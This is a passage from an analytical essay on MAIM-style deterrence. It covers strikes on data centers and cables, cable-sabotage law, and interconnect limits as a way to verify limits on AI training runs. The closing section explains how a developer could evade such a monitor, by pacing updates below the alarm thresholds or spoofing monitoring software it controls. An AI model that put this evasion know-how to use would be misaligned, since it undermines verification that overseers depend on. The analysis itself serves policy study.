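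The attackers may have chosen to hit buildings more because of the weapons they had than because of the targets' value. A drone can find a data center and set it on fire, but it is poorly suited to cutting a buried cable. Russia also hit communications, damaging facilities of two large Ukrainian telecommunications companies, and a strike on September 23 disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, listed undersea cables, data centers and AI facilities as being at risk if the United States attacked again.

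These strikes are very weak evidence of whether a rival would try to stop an AI training run. The countries involved were already at war, and their leaders or outside observers gave other motives for the strikes. A CNN analysis in Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), describes an Iranian strategy of answering military force with economic pain, which also included attacks on refineries and tourist attractions. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) treats the Yandex strikes as part of a wider campaign against the Russian economy.

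Two of the Yandex sites house all three of the company's supercomputers for training AI, but Yandex has not disclosed whether the strikes damaged them. The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, just over 1 percent of Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example. News reports are also a biased sample, because a burning data center is hard to miss and a secret cable cut might be mistaken for an accident.

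### Would survivable links make conflict less likely?

Analysts of nuclear command usually think survivable links ease the pressure to fire early. Under MAIM, spare routes between AI training sites may instead increase the pressure to attack early, because they protect a project that rivals need to be able to disable.

In that respect, missile defense is the closer Cold War comparison. The superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit systems for shooting down missiles, since each wanted to be sure its own missiles could reach their targets. Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar understandings not to fortify data centers.

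Good links also make it more useful to spread a run over many sites. If one of Epoch AI's 23 sites is destroyed, the run loses about 4 percent of its computing power on average, and the other sites can continue if they remain connected. If the links are poor, an attacker might stop the run without touching any site.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney cite distributed training as a reason to doubt MAIM, because it makes AI less dependent on particular buildings. They add that a company can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. A government that doubts its sabotage will work has trouble making a convincing threat, especially when the attack could start a war. The 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

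Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them takes time and money away from research. A government that hardened its data centers despite warnings would also confirm its rivals' fears. One reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article accepted that dispersing the computers would weaken MAIM, and suggested that governments might agree to keep them concentrated and unprotected.

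Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a country from pursuing AI, because giving up its program would be about as bad as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still slow a determined rival by forcing it to spend heavily on protection. That is plausible for underground data centers but much less so for fiber, which is cheap compared with the buildings and servers it connects.

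Rivals might also disagree about what spare fiber is for. Separate cable entrances are worth their cost just for the accidental outages they prevent, so a rival can't infer a developer's intentions from them. Dozens of extra routes are hard to justify as protection against accidents, and a suspicious government could take them as preparation to keep operating under attack.

Yet vulnerable links could also make a crisis more dangerous. If governments expected sabotage, an ordinary digging accident might look like the start of an attack. When the lines to Colorado went dead in 1961, Strategic Air Command prepared its bombers before anyone knew the cause. A training run that continues after a cut gives its owner time to find out what happened. Fragile links are also easy to sabotage, which might tempt a rival to act early and on weak evidence. Making the links sturdier could prevent some attacks,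 but it could also lead a government determined to act to attack the sites instead.

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months from three judgments: a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Each of the last two assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

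0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one analyst's personal estimates. The second figure would have to be much lower if saboteurs could only attack links, because such attacks would rarely cause a six-month delay.

### Cable law and deterrence

Frazier (2026), in *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era*, argues that the undersea cable system limits what the United States can achieve in AI. Frazier quotes a Meta executive who calls data centers without cables between them "really expensive warehouses." The argument is stronger for AI services sold abroad than for training, since a training run whose sites are all in one country doesn't need undersea cables.

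In Frazier's account, deterrence depends on what an attack costs the attacker, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does. American law adds little to the cost. The Submarine Cable Act of 1888 sets a fine of $5,000 for breaking a cable deliberately and $500 for breaking one through negligence. In New Zealand, the fine can reach about $152,500. If a saboteur had a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $500 in the United States and about $15,000 in New Zealand. The larger fine might deter a fishing company, but not a government that had hired a ship to break the cable.

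Several of Frazier's proposals would make attacks easier to detect or less harmful. Every cable that lands in the United States needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission, and Congress could require license holders to install sensors that detect nearby threats and to report what they find. It could also ban anchoring and trawling in zones with many cables, as Australia, New Zealand and Denmark do. Such zones need enforcement, and even then they may not be enough, since the two cable faults off Perth in August 2026 were inside one.

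Frazier also wants cables laid farther apart, because a single ship dragged its anchor across six of them in 2008. Operators would need repair contracts lasting at least ten years. Average repair time fell from 78 days in 2022 to 32 days in 2025, but Frazier expects it to rise again as the number of cables grows and old repair ships need replacing.

Most of these measures would not protect a cable beside an American railroad. Separate routes and guaranteed repair crews would help on land too, since a rival has little to gain from breaking a link that crews will restore the same day. Both measures work against accidents as well as attacks, and neither depends on identifying the attacker, which investigators often cannot do for months, if at all.

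### Links as a place to inspect

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would need a way to check that everyone was complying. One possible method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, explain why an interconnect limit could block large training runs but still let a company serve its customers. Copies of a model that only answer users' questions have no gradients to exchange, so each can work alone.

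DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each, its gradient is about 1.34 terabytes. If a training step takes ten seconds, each copy of the model has to exchange on the order of 100 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips answering questions needs about one megabyte per second, roughly a hundred-thousandth as much.

In their proposed procedure, the inspecting side and the developer first agree on a limit. The developer then installs monitoring software, and the inspector checks its reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two machines with two AI chips each:

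| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Training with DiLoCo, 500 local steps | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Answering text questions | About 10 kilobytes per second |

An alarm set at one megabyte per second detected training both with and without DiLoCo. DiLoCo reduced the total data from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still easy to see.

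A more careful cheat could send each update slowly. The DiLoCo test used a model with eight billion parameters, so an update at 4 bits per parameter would be 4 gigabytes. Spreading it evenly over a little more than two hours would keep the traffic below both the main alarm and a second one set at 2 gigabytes per hour, though the model might learn less well because of the delay. For Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, an update would be 36 terabytes, and sending it over one connection at a megabyte per second would take more than a year. The limit is much harder to evade with very large models, at least until researchers find training methods that communicate less.

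Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" because the developer controls the machines that run the monitoring software. Their monitor also takes readings only every 15 seconds, so it can miss short bursts. They have not tested whether the limit would catch reinforcement learning, which needs less communication than ordinary training.

The tested limit applies between machines inside a data center. A limit on inter-site links alone would not affect any training run that fits on one campus, though it could constrain a developer that needed several sites to get enough power. Inspectors would also have to know about every cable. Expanding Epoch AI's network from 23 links to 69 would triple the number they had to monitor, and one undeclared cable of the same capacity would be enough for two sites to train together at full speed.
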